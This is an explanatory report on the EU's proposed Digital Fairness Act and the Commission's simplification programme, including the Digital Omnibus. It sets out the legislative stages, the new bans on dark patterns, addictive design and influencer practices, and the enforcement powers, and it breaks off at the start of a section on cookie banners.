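# The Digital Fairness Act and the EU's simplification agenda in 2026

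## The two programmes and where they stand

The Digital Fairness Act (DFA) is a proposed European Union law on how businesses may treat consumers, online and offline. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the proposal on 11 November 2026. It would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's 2005 law against misleading and aggressive selling. It would also add duties on newer practices such as influencer marketing, addictive design and dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make.

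The same Commission has spent the past two years trying to cut back EU rules, in a campaign it calls simplification. The part of that campaign closest to the DFA is the Digital Omnibus, a pair of proposals from November 2025 to amend EU law on data, privacy and artificial intelligence. The Commission is therefore asking legislators both to extend digital law and to trim it. Whether these requests conflict depends partly on what the texts contain and partly on what people mean by "simplification". One of the two Omnibus proposals is already law, while the DFA was proposed less than a month ago.

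### How an EU proposal becomes law

The Commission drafts a bill and sends it to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the 27 member states sit. These two bodies share the power to legislate, and each works out its own position on the text. In Parliament, a committee usually amends the bill before the full house votes. In the Council, national officials negotiate over a series of compromise drafts from whichever country holds the six-month presidency.

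Once Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in three-way talks, or trilogues. Any deal they reach is political, and Parliament and the Council must each still approve the wording, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* noted in 2026, shortly after one such deal. The law is then published in the EU's Official Journal and enters into force, though many of its duties may start months or years later. A bill can also fail before it is adopted. Daily Baltic's *Commission scales back 2027 legislative plans* (2026) reported that the Commission would withdraw an energy taxation reform that had been stuck since 2021.

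The difference between the two main forms of EU law, regulations and directives, matters a good deal for the DFA. A regulation binds companies and people directly, with the same wording in every member state. A directive sets a result that each government must achieve by writing rules into national law, a step called transposition. Countries word their rules differently and sometimes add requirements of their own, known as gold-plating, so a trader who sells across the EU under a directive deals with up to 27 national laws.

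The UCPD is a directive that sets a single standard, which in principle countries can neither exceed nor fall below, but national interpretations have still drifted apart. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives two reasons for choosing a regulation instead. The first is that a regulation would replace "27 transposing regimes" and leave less room for such drift. The second is that the Commission wants the power to enforce consumer law itself in some cases, and it regards directly applicable EU law as a legal precondition for that. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, in *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), considers enforcement "the real reason" for the switch.

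One part of the consumer package would still be a directive. The Commission published this simplification directive alongside the DFA. It would amend the Consumer Rights Directive (the 2011 law on what traders must tell consumers before they buy and on consumers' right to withdraw) and the ePrivacy Directive (the law behind cookie banners). Because it amends directives, each member state would have to change its own law before traders got any relief.

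### The simplification programme

The drive to simplify grew out of worry about Europe's economy. In a 2024 report on EU competitiveness, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, listed the burden of regulation among the causes of weak growth. The Commission set targets for reducing it in February 2025, in a policy paper called *A Simpler and Faster Europe*. By the end of its mandate in 2029, it wants to cut administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The general target amounts to €37.5 billion a year, out of an estimated total burden of €150 billion.

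These targets cover administrative costs, which are the costs of reporting, keeping records and supplying information. They exclude what a firm spends on changing its products to comply with a rule, such as most of the cost of redesigning a shop's checkout page.

Each autumn the European Commission publishes a work programme, a list of the main initiatives it plans for the following year. In its factsheet on the 2026 programme, *Commission work programme* (2025), the Commission called simplification "the central goal". In *2026 Commission work programme*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Ioannides, Dalli and Anglmayer (2025) noted that the Commission had committed itself to simplification, implementation and enforcement for its whole mandate. Enforcement was a new emphasis that year.

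The main instrument is the omnibus package, which The Brussels Times, in *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026), described as a bundle of measures that amend several laws at once. The full title of the data part of the Digital Omnibus, given in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), lists eight laws to amend and four to repeal. Bundling replaces a dozen negotiations with one and lets drafters align rules that refer to one another. However, it also means that a dispute over trade secrets can delay an unrelated change to cookie banners that everyone agrees on.

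The programme has grown quickly. In October 2025 the Commission counted six omnibus packages and put the savings from its proposals at more than €8.6 billion, according to EUbusiness, a news site. A year later, the European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) put the totals at 12 packages and €22.3 billion a year, roughly three-fifths of the €37.5 billion target. The Commission says the measures "could" save this much "once fully implemented", but several are still bills, and businesses have saved less than this so far.

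### The Digital Omnibus: one part in force, one part waiting

The Commission published both parts of the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) says the Omnibus is promoted as saving €5 billion by 2029.

The AI part postpones key obligations in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. It also eases requirements for some businesses and adds new prohibitions. The data part would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the cookie rules, the law on access to data and the duties to report cybersecurity incidents.

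The AI part moved fast because the obligations it was meant to delay would otherwise have started in August 2026. Negotiators expected a deal in late April but missed that date over a list of product-safety laws. Parliament approved the text in mid-June. Its 16 June announcement, *AI Act* (2026), presented the simplification measures together with a ban on "nudifier" apps, which generate nude images of real people. The Council gave its approval by the end of the month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, dates the adoption to 8 July, presumably the day of signature. The law was published on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the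 law firm White & Case. The whole process, from proposal to law, took a little over eight months.

The data part had no such deadline. The Cypriot presidency of the Council issued a first compromise on the data-access rules on 15 April 2026 and a third compromise text on 21 May. In a progress report, the Council saw convergence on most of the privacy provisions but still listed the data-access rules as open. Pisonero's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported in June that Cyprus still hoped for a common position by the end of that month. Cyprus did not reach one before Ireland took over the presidency in July.

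The member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026, the date of the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Some accounts give 22 October, when the text became public. The Council's version differs from the Commission's on several points. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the Council keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to change, and prefers national portals for incident reports to a single European one.

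All of this is a bargaining position, and every line could still change before a final deal, according to *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), from the German AI site KIberblick. *Daten-Omnibus* also cites an estimate that Parliament would settle its own position in February 2027. Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumer protection, told a conference that he hopes for the first quarter of 2027, as Duball reported on 23 November in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*. Kai Zenner, who advises a German MEP on digital policy, said at the same conference that he expected the work to run past February. Trilogues cannot begin until Parliament has settled its position, so the data part is unlikely to become law until well into 2027.

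### From the Fitness Check to the consumer package

The DFA's official starting point is the Fitness Check, a Commission evaluation of three consumer law directives, published on 3 October 2024. It broadly concluded that the directives were still needed but had gaps online. The political decision to act came slightly earlier, in a mission letter of 17 September 2024 in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gave McGrath the task of dealing with dark patterns, influencer marketing, addictive design and exploitative profiling. Parliament had asked for legislation on addictive design in December 2023. The Fitness Check was therefore not the only thing that set the DFA in motion, although the Commission could have known its findings before publication.

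The European Commission opened a public consultation on the DFA on 17 July 2025. Its announcement, *Commission launches open consultation on the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act* (2025), said the DFA was to strengthen consumer protection while "simplifying rules for businesses". Simplification was therefore part of the plan well before critics began to contrast the DFA with the wider programme. The consultation was due to last 12 weeks, until 9 October, but the Commission kept it open until 24 October. According to *Digital Fairness Act*, a page by the European Parliament's research service, consumer organisations wanted tighter rules, while platforms such as TikTok saw very little need for them.

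Three days before the consultation closed, the Commission adopted its work programme for 2026 and scheduled the DFA for the last quarter of that year. On 19 November 2025, it confirmed the planned digital consumer protection rules in the 2030 Consumer Agenda, its strategy for consumer policy. The same day, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would loosen existing rules on data and AI.

On 4 November 2026 the Commission published its work programme for 2027, in which it gave a short list of new initiatives and asked Parliament and Council for "rapid delivery of the key proposals already on the table". It proposed the DFA a week later, and the timing drew more comment than the earlier coincidence of dates. *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge* (Peters, 2026) presents the objection of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA),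 a trade group of technology companies. Alexandre Roure, the CCIA's head of policy in Europe, said the Commission had just "formally pledged to prioritise implementing and enforcing the rules already on the books".

The programme's opening pages commit the Commission to "deliver, implement and enforce further ambitious policies", which leaves room for new laws, and they list protecting children from online harm among the aims for digital policy. The DFA came from the previous year's programme, and the Commission delivered it in the quarter it had announced.

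The Commission and CCIA also mean different things by "enforcement". The Commission cited 874 new infringement procedures, the highest number in ten years, as evidence that it had stepped up enforcement. Those are cases against governments that fail to apply EU law. CCIA's complaint is about rules for companies, which national authorities largely enforce, so the figure is weak evidence of how often traders are penalised for dark patterns. Still, CCIA's objection does not depend on the exact wording of the pledge. If the existing rules against manipulative design go largely unenforced, it is fair to ask why more rules should come before better enforcement.

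The package of 11 November has three parts: the DFA, the simplification directive and a revised CPC Regulation. The CPC Regulation governs cooperation between national consumer authorities, and the revision would let the Commission investigate and fine traders in large cross-border cases. The package also relies on the KIDS Act, a separate proposal of September 2026 on the safety of minors online.

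| Proposal | Form | Published | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Omnibus, AI part | Regulation | 19 November 2025 | In force since 27 July 2026 |
| Digital Omnibus, data part | Regulation | 19 November 2025 | Council has a position; Parliament does not; no trilogues yet |
| Digital Fairness Act | Regulation | 11 November 2026 | Neither Parliament nor Council has a position |
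| Simplification directive | Directive | 11 November 2026 | Neither Parliament nor Council has a position |
| Revised CPC Regulation | Regulation | 11 November 2026 | Neither Parliament nor Council has a position |

The Council alone took eleven months to agree on the data part. The DFA is at least as contentious and has no deadline, so a final text before 2028 would be quick. By then the data part may have changed some of the privacy law that the DFA has to work alongside.

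### Three meanings of "simplification"

McGrath told the November conference that simplification "does not mean deregulation", but less duplication, more coherence, more legal certainty and lower compliance costs. His definition combines clearer rules with lower costs and excludes deregulation. Much of the argument over both programmes comes from people who have different ones of these three ideas in mind when they talk about simplification.

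Simplification can mean fewer or clearer rules. The test is whether someone who has to follow the law can find out what it requires without reading five acts and 27 national versions of each. The two aims can conflict. A list of specific prohibited designs is much longer than a vague general ban on unfair practices, but a web designer may find it far easier to follow.

Simplification can also mean lower costs for business, which both the 25% target and the €22.3 billion figure measure. But costs can fall while the law stays just as complicated. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the AI Act overregulates, makes this criticism of the AI part of the Digital Omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Raposo finds the changes "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. A company that gets an extra year to comply saves money, but the rules it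 must then follow are no easier to understand.

Critics of the Digital Omnibus usually object that it would weaken protection. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The Digital Omnibus* that simplification "should not come at the expense of people's fundamental rights". The privacy organisation noyb says in *AI* that the Council's position creates "massive loopholes for AI". Rudl (2026) makes the same criticism in the headline *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (more AI training, less data protection). These objections would still apply if the new text were clear and saved billions.

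One provision can fit all three meanings. The Commission wanted the GDPR to state that information is not necessarily personal data just because somebody could use it to identify a person. McGrath defended the Commission's changes to the GDPR as an update in line with court rulings and regulators' opinions, in effect a claim that they made the law clearer. Companies holding information that no longer counted as personal data would have had fewer duties, and so lower costs. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor, objected that the change "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data", and so the reach of the GDPR's protection.

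The same distinctions apply to the DFA, but with different results. Replacing 27 national laws with one text would make the rules clearer, unless the new text duplicates other EU laws, as CCIA says it does. Nearly twenty new obligations will cost businesses money, whatever the package saves them elsewhere. The DFA is also meant to increase consumer protection. It can therefore simplify the rules while adding to the burden on businesses, and a total in euros, however carefully the Commission calculates it, can measure only the cost.

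## What the consumer package would add and what it would remove

The consumer package would add far more rules than it would remove. Most of the additions are in the DFA's "digital fairness" chapter, which covers topics from dark patterns to free trials. The Commission has split the removals between the DFA and the simplification directive. The revised CPC Regulation mainly changes who can investigate and punish traders.

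Outside the digital fairness chapter, the DFA mostly repeats the UCPD. The European Commission says it has carried over the general ban on unfair practices, the rules on misleading and aggressive selling, and the blacklist of practices that are always unfair. These rules apply to market stalls as much as to apps, so *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, by the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), calls the DFA's title a misnomer and suggests "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation".

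Under the UCPD's general ban, an authority must show that a practice fell short of professional diligence and was likely to distort an average consumer's choices. For a blacklisted practice, it only has to show that the trader did it. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, Article 5(4)(c) of the DFA would make any breach of the digital fairness chapter unfair in itself. If a video app lacked an off switch that the chapter required, nobody would have to prove that the missing switch changed what an average viewer did.

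Some of the DFA's duties are new, and some restate existing consumer law or official guidance. The rest take rules that already bind online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, and extend them to every trader.

| Provision | What it would ban or require | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10(1) | Ban on interfaces that deceive or manipulate | Platform rule extended |
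| Article 10(2), Annex I | Outright ban on ten dark patterns | Mostly restated |
| Article 11(1)–(3) | Labels on influencer advertising; no direct appeals to children to buy | Restated, with fixed labels |
| Article 11(6) | Brands must make sure their influencers comply | New as an express duty |
| Article 12 | Ban on ads that rely on profiling minors or on sensitive data | Platform rule extended |
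| Article 13 | Ban on harmful personalised prices for minors and vulnerable consumers | New |
| Article 14 | Real-money prices beside virtual ones | Restated guidance |
| Article 14 | Virtual currencies off by default for minors | New |
| Rules on gambling-like features | No paid loot boxes or pay-to-win for minors | New |
| Article 17 | Off switch for addictive features | New |
| Article 20 | Active acceptance before a free trial becomes a paid contract | New |
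| Rules on renewal and termination | Reminders; a way to cancel online | New at EU level |
| Rules on ticket prices | Current and highest price shown in virtual queues | New |
| Rules on customer service | Access to a human | New for most traders |
| Rules on AI agents | Rights for consumers whose software buys for them | New |

### Deceptive design

Article 10(1) would ban online interfaces that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or that otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Much of the wording comes from Article 25 of the DSA. But Article 25 binds only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, which publish material on behalf of their users, and it does not apply to practices that the UCPD or the GDPR already covers. Article 10 would also apply to an airline that sells its own tickets on its own website, which is outside Article 25 because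 the airline is not a platform.

The UCPD already prohibits the airline from tricking people, but a breach is hard to prove. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness, But Still Want Users To Do the Work*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), a policy adviser at EDRi, writes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but that the practices spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. Duball reports that McGrath gave much the same account in November, saying national consumer authorities "didn't feel that the law was sufficiently clear and solid" for them to act.

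The Commission would add ten dark patterns to the 2005 blacklist, including false claims that stock is low, pre-ticked extras, fake notifications, nagging pop-ups and deliberately complicated ways of refusing an offer. EU law already deals with several of these. The blacklist bans false claims that an offer is about to end, and the Consumer Rights Directive lets shoppers reclaim money paid for pre-ticked extras. Nagging is less clearly covered, because the blacklist bans persistent unwanted selling by phone, fax or email, and a pop-up inside an app doesn't fit that description well.

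The list could also grow without a new law. At present only Parliament and the Council can change the UCPD's blacklist, through the legislative procedure. Article 10(3) would let the Commission add dark patterns to the list or modify its entries by delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block but not amend. The EU treaties allow this only for the non-essential elements of a law, and the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts the usual argument over what counts as essential. A ban on a common sales technique might well be essential.

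The power to add to the blacklist by delegated act would cover only the digital part of the list, so blacklisting a new trick in doorstep selling would still require the full legislative procedure. Sibony and colleagues would extend the power to the whole list. For businesses, a specific entry is easier to follow than a general ban, but a design that was lawful when a company paid for it could be blacklisted after much less debate than a change in the law involves.

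Article 29 would ban any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the digital fairness chapter. For example, a company would be unlikely to meet its duty to provide an off switch if it put the switch five menus deep.

### Influencers

The DFA would define influencers as traders who use "their popularity among their audience" to promote products for payment. They would have to label every promotional message "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration". On platforms that the DSA covers, they would have to use the labelling tool that the DSA already requires those platforms to provide.

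The UCPD already requires traders to disclose advertising, since it treats hiding the commercial purpose of a message as misleading. The DFA adds a fixed form of words and makes clear that each message needs its own label. France prescribed the same two labels, in French, in a 2023 law on influencers. An influencer with followers in several countries now has to work out whose labelling rules apply, so a more detailed EU rule could make compliance simpler.

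Most of the protection for children is also existing law. The 2005 blacklist already bans advertising that directly urges children to buy something or to pester their parents for it. Article 11 would repeat this ban for influencers. It would also bar them from presenting unsuitable products as suitable for minors, and from promoting dangerous products or products that the law bars from advertising altogether.

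The more significant change is that Article 11(6) would require brands to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they pay comply. Authorities can find a cosmetics company more easily than they can find several hundred influencers, and the company can stop the payments.

### Personalised advertising and prices

Article 12 would restrict advertising based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things about someone. A trader could not target such ads at a person it knows "with reasonable certainty" to be a minor, or base them on the GDPR's special categories of data, such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The DSA already imposes both limits on online platforms, and Article 12 would extend them to other traders. For example, an online pharmacy could not use what it knows about a customer's illness to choose which ads to show them.

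The DFA would not oblige traders to collect extra data to find out whether someone is a minor, so a shop that does not know its customers' ages could carry on much as before. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment (its study of the options, costs and benefits) included a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 does not contain it. A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model", as Stroebele Romero (2026) reports in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will* (how the EU wants to protect consumers online).

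Article 13 would go further beyond existing law but protect fewer people. Since 2022 traders have had to tell consumers when an automated system has personalised a price. The DFA would ban personalised prices based on profiling if the pricing is reasonably likely to cause harm, the consumer is a minor or vulnerable, and the trader knows this with reasonable certainty. If a retailer's software estimates a 60% chance that a shopper is in financial distress, the retailer would have a decent argument that it lacked that certainty.

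Much then depends on who counts as vulnerable. The UCPD refers to "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Article 5(3) would replace this with disability, age, credulity, or a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from a person's situation as well as from belonging to a group. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, pointing out that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries may change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies can observe such states and adapt to them. The new wording could cover these circumstances in principle, but few tired shoppers could show that their tiredness was grave enough to impair their judgment.

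### Virtual currencies and gambling-like features

Many games sell their own currency, such as gems or coins, which players spend on items. If 500 gems cost €4.99 and an outfit costs 350 gems, Article 14 would require the game to show that the outfit costs about €3.49.

National consumer authorities have already moved towards this. In March 2025 their EU network published principles on in-game currencies. The network considered that the Consumer Rights Directive's information duties, including the duty to state the price, apply when a player exchanges in-game currency for an item. The law firm Osborne Clarke, in *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025), was not sure that this reading matched the law as it stood. Article 14 would settle the question for prices.

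The default setting for minors has no such precedent. If a product is aimed at minors, or the trader knows that minors use it, the trader would have to keep virtual currencies switched off for them until a parent approves. The second condition could apply to a great many games that publishers market to adults.

For under-18s, the European Commission would also ban paid loot boxes, which are packages whose contents the player learns only after paying. Adults could still buy them, but publishers would have to disclose the odds and let every player switch the feature off. Apple has required apps in its store to disclose odds since 2017, so the disclosure duty would change little for mobile games. The loot box ban would change more. So would a second ban for minors, on features that let players pay to win or to progress faster, because many free games earn their money from such features.

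A rule for under-18s only works if the game can identify which players are under 18. The DFA leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, which legislators have not yet passed.

### Addictive features

Article 17 covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, such as autoplay, endless scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row (streaks) and certain interactions with AI systems. A feature would count if the trader designed it to have that effect or could reasonably have foreseen the effect. Traders would have to let users switch such features off. The Commission could add further features by delegated act.

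Consumer law has usually dealt with purchases, and scrolling is not a purchase. Article 3(3) addresses this by stating that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the UCPD's term for the choices it protects. Sibony and colleagues treat this as a clarification of how people already interpret the UCPD. The new duty to build a switch therefore rests on a fairly old legal basis.

The Commission considered a stronger rule, under which these features would be off until an adult chose to turn them on. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. She adds that among respondents to the public consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% favoured an opt-in. That figure excludes people who wanted no action, and the respondents chose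 to take part, so it is poor evidence of what most Europeans would prefer. It does show that the Commission chose a weaker remedy than most respondents who wanted action had favoured.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, defended the choice at the launch. She said that many adults like some of these features, such as streaks for exercise and language learning, according to Stroebele Romero. She added that the off switch would have to be "very visible". The KIDS Act would ban the features for children, so the disagreement is only about adults.

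Article 17's relationship to the rest of the DFA is less clear. An endless feed might also be a manipulative interface under Article 10, or unfair under the general ban. Domínguez de Olazábal asks whether such a feature could be unlawful even when the user can turn it off, and wants legislators to settle this so that companies cannot use the off switch as a defence. Companies have as much reason to want an answer before they pay for the redesign.

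### Subscriptions, ticket prices, human contact and AI agents

At present, a trader can generally start charging at the end of a free trial if it explained this when the customer signed up, so customers who forget to cancel have to pay. Article 20 would require the trader to send a reminder and obtain the customer's active acceptance before the trial became a paid contract, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid subscription*. This may be the chapter's most expensive provision for companies that earn money from forgetful customers.

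Later articles would require traders to send a reminder before a contract renews automatically and to provide a termination button so consumers can cancel online. Since June 2026, EU law has required online sellers to provide a similar function for withdrawing from a contract in its first 14 days. The DFA would extend this to the rest of the contract. German law has required a cancellation button since July 2022, so most companies with German customers have already built one.

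The DFA would also regulate dynamic pricing, in which prices change with demand, for cultural and sporting events. Companies would have to show people waiting in a virtual queue the current price in real time and the highest price it could reach, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The price could still rise while they waited.

Consumers would gain a right to communicate with a human in customer service. A similar right already exists for financial services sold at a distance, where customers dealing with a chatbot can ask for a person before they sign. The duty would be new for most other traders. A large company that has replaced its call centre with software would have to hire people, but a small shop whose owner answers the phone would not have to change anything.

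The Commission also promises "clear rights" for consumers who use an AI agent to shop on their behalf, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026). The phrase doesn't specify whether the seller or the company that supplies the agent would owe these rights. In the 2025 consultation, according to Osborne Clarke, the Commission asked whether traders could give less information when a consumer's digital assistant concludes the contract, an idea it raised as a simplification. A year later, it was presenting AI agents mainly as a matter of consumer rights.

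### Investigations, fines and deadlines

The Commission can currently coordinate joint action by national consumer authorities but cannot enforce consumer law itself. Article 30(4) of the DFA would limit its new powers under the revised CPC Regulation to "widespread infringements with a Union dimension". In the current CPC Regulation, that term means a breach that harms consumers in at least two-thirds of the member states, together accounting for at least two-thirds of the EU's population. If the revision keeps that definition, a few dozen large companies might be at risk of Commission enforcement, while all others would still deal with national authorities.

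The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog places this ceiling in Article 35(6) of the DFA, EUbusiness places it in the CPC revision, and *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) attributes it to a separate enforcement reform. The DFA probably sets the amount and the CPC Regulation the procedure for imposing it, which fits Article 30(4)'s reference to the Commission's powers. The two bills would then depend on each other. If legislators passed the DFA but let the CPC revision stall, the Commission would have no procedure for imposing the fine.

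The basis for national fines in coordinated cases would not change. Each country's maximum must be at least 4% of the trader's turnover in the member states concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. For a company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover, €1 billion of it from the countries where it broke the rules, a national ceiling of 4% would limit the fine to €40 million, while the Commission could impose up to €600 million.

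The CPC revision would also set deadlines for the main steps in cross-border cases and improve coordination when several countries fine the same trader. Companies from outside the EU would have to appoint a legal representative inside it. A single Commission investigation could be simpler for a multinational than parallel inquiries from several authorities.

The DFA would apply 12 months after it entered into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog calls this short for a law that requires changes to interfaces across all online selling. Companies had two years to prepare for the GDPR.

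### What would go

The 27 national versions of the UCPD are the largest thing the package would remove. The DFA would also write into law some interpretations from the Commission's long 2021 guidance document, so companies would have less to look up.

This gain has limits. The many national versions already share a common standard, which reduces the differences between them. Countries could still go further on financial services, property, doorstep selling and commercial excursions (trips that traders organise to sell to the people on them), because the DFA keeps the existing exceptions. Other national laws would also remain. For example, Belgium's gambling regulator has treated paid loot boxes as illegal gambling since 2018, for adults as well as children, under gambling law that the DFA is not intended to replace.

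The simplification directive would lighten the information duties for repeat purchases inside apps. Traders must now give full information before each transaction. If the national authorities are right about virtual currencies, a player who buys ten items in an evening should receive the same details ten times. According to Osborne Clarke, the Commission reasons that people who see too much information start to filter it out. This is plausible, and few players would need a company's postal address repeated with every purchase. Players should still see what each item costs, since Article 14 would require a real-money price on it.

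Its other main change concerns the right to withdraw from digital media subscriptions, and it is harder to tell whether consumers would lose anything from this change. The present rules depend on whether a streaming subscription counts as "digital content" or a "digital service". Suppose someone pays €15 for a month of films and withdraws after ten days. If streaming is a service, the customer pays €5 for the ten days and gets €10 back. If it is content, the customer may have lost the right to withdraw on gaining access to the films, provided certain conditions were met. The question had reached the Court of Justice of the EU by 2025.

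Streaming companies fear that people will sign up, watch a whole series and ask for their money back. In the consultation, the Commission spoke of "rebalancing" the right of withdrawal while keeping people's right to change their minds. According to EUbusiness, it now promises "clearer rules" on how to cancel within the withdrawal period. But any clear rule has to favour one side. If the final version lets companies keep more of the €15 than they could under the service reading, it will both simplify the rules and reduce consumers' rights.

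The DFA contains smaller cuts of its own. Under the UCPD, an advertisement that gives a product's main features and price is an invitation to purchase and must include the trader's geographical address. Article 7(4) would drop this requirement for traders who do not sell directly to consumers, including influencers. Many influencers work from home, so the exemption would protect their privacy and save them some paperwork. A consumer with a complaint would normally turn to the seller anyway.

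The Commission would also delete Article 16e of the Consumer Rights Directive, which deals with deceptive design in financial services sold at a distance, because Article 10 of the DFA would cover the same practices. This would simplify the law by replacing a special rule with a general one, and protection should stay about the same.

The directive's effect on the ePrivacy Directive is less certain. The proposal's full title names that law, but the European Commission's summary of the proposal in the DFA's explanatory memorandum mentions only amendments to the Consumer Rights Directive. The ePrivacy Directive governs marketing calls and emails as well as cookies, so its appearance in the title does not mean that cookie banners would change. The Digital Omnibus would amend the cookie rules in any case.

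Two further ideas from the 2025 consultation are missing from the highlights the Commission published in November. One was to exempt all food from the EU rules on announcing price reductions, and the other to let traders give certain information in digital form only. Osborne Clarke thought the food exemption would do little to reduce fragmentation.

### The Commission's case for the package

In *Commission strengthens consumer protection laws, making them fit for the digital age* (2026), the European Commission says it aims for the same high level of protection online as offline. In the explanatory memorandum, it says the simplification measures can reduce burdens "without loss of consumer protection". On launch day, McGrath promised "simpler rules and fairer competition for businesses" and stricter enforcement, as quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers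 from online scams* (2026).

At the November conference, McGrath denied that simplification meant deregulation and called the DFA a "safety net", because none of the EU's recent digital laws covers the full range of commercial practices towards consumers. According to Duball, he also said that the new proposals were "not obstacles to growth at all", because they give businesses confidence to invest and citizens confidence to take part in the digital economy.

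The texts mostly support McGrath on deregulation. The DFA keeps the substance of the UCPD and adds much to it. The address exemption and the lighter duties for in-app purchases would deprive consumers of some information, but little that they use. The streaming rule deserves the most attention because it could shift money from subscribers to companies, although the Commission describes it as a clarification.

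Only some provisions would deliver the promised increase in legal certainty. The blacklist and the influencer labels are specific enough for a company to check its own pages against. But traders would also have to decide what they know "with reasonable certainty", which prices are "reasonably likely to cause harm" and which features they should have foreseen would encourage compulsive use. Authorities and courts will need years to settle what those phrases mean. One advantage of a regulation is that every trader in the EU can rely on the same interpretation from the Court of Justice.

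The package's effect on compliance costs, which McGrath wants to lower, depends on the trader. With a single text, a company that sells in twenty countries might save enough on legal advice to offset part of the cost of its new duties. A company that sells only in Portugal already deals with just one of the 27 national versions, so it would take on the same duties and save much less. Smaller firms are more likely to be in this position.

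A better argument for the Commission is that governments were already writing national rules. Germany's cancellation button and France's influencer labels both came before any EU equivalent. Without the DFA, traders might have ended up with many of the same duties anyway, in several national versions. This argument is strong for subscriptions and influencers but weaker for the off switch or the ban on personalised prices, because it is much harder to predict that most governments would have acted on those.

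The timing of the changes would not help the Commission's case. The DFA's duties would start after 12 months, but the lighter information duties and the new withdrawal rules are in a directive, which governments often get about two years to transpose. If legislators passed both texts on the same day and allowed the usual time, a games company would have to rebuild its shop for the DFA while still sending players the repeated information that the Commission considers unnecessary.

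## The Digital Fairness Act compared with the Digital Omnibus and existing law

A trader covered by the DFA would also have to follow the GDPR and the cookie rules, and perhaps the DSA and the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus has changed one of these laws and would change others. Two laws conflict if a trader cannot obey one without breaking the other. They duplicate each other if they impose the same duty, and complement each other if each covers something the other leaves out.

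By these definitions, the DFA and the Omnibus rarely conflict. There is some duplication, though less than the trade association CCIA suggests. The more serious problem is that two of the DFA's bans depend on a GDPR definition that the Commission wants to narrow. The table uses the Commission's version of each bill that is not yet law.

| Subject | Digital Omnibus and other laws | DFA | Relationship |
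|---|---|---|---|
| Design of cookie banners | Omnibus: refusal with one click | Ban on manipulative design | Partly duplicate |
| Sensitive data in advertising | GDPR: usually allowed with explicit consent | Ban | Complement |
| Other profiling of adults for advertising | Omnibus: narrower definition of personal data | No new limit | Do not meet |
| Meaning of "profiling" | Omnibus: narrower definition of personal data | Bans rely on the GDPR's definition | Omnibus could weaken the DFA |
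| Training AI on personal data | Omnibus: easier to justify | No specific rule | Do not meet |
| Customer service chatbots | AI Act: people must know they are dealing with AI | Access to a human | Complement |
| Shopping agents | AI Act: no specific rights against sellers | New rights | Complement |
| Deceptive design on platforms | DSA Article 25 | Article 10 | DFA would largely take over |
| Addictive design for minors | KIDS Act: ban | Leaves this to the KIDS Act | Complement |
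| Addictive design for adults | DSA: the largest platforms must reduce risks | Off switch | Partly duplicate |

### Cookie consent and banners

Websites show cookie banners because the ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a site stores or reads information on a visitor's device. A site doesn't need consent for what the visitor has asked it to do, such as remembering the contents of a shopping basket. The GDPR sets the conditions for valid consent.

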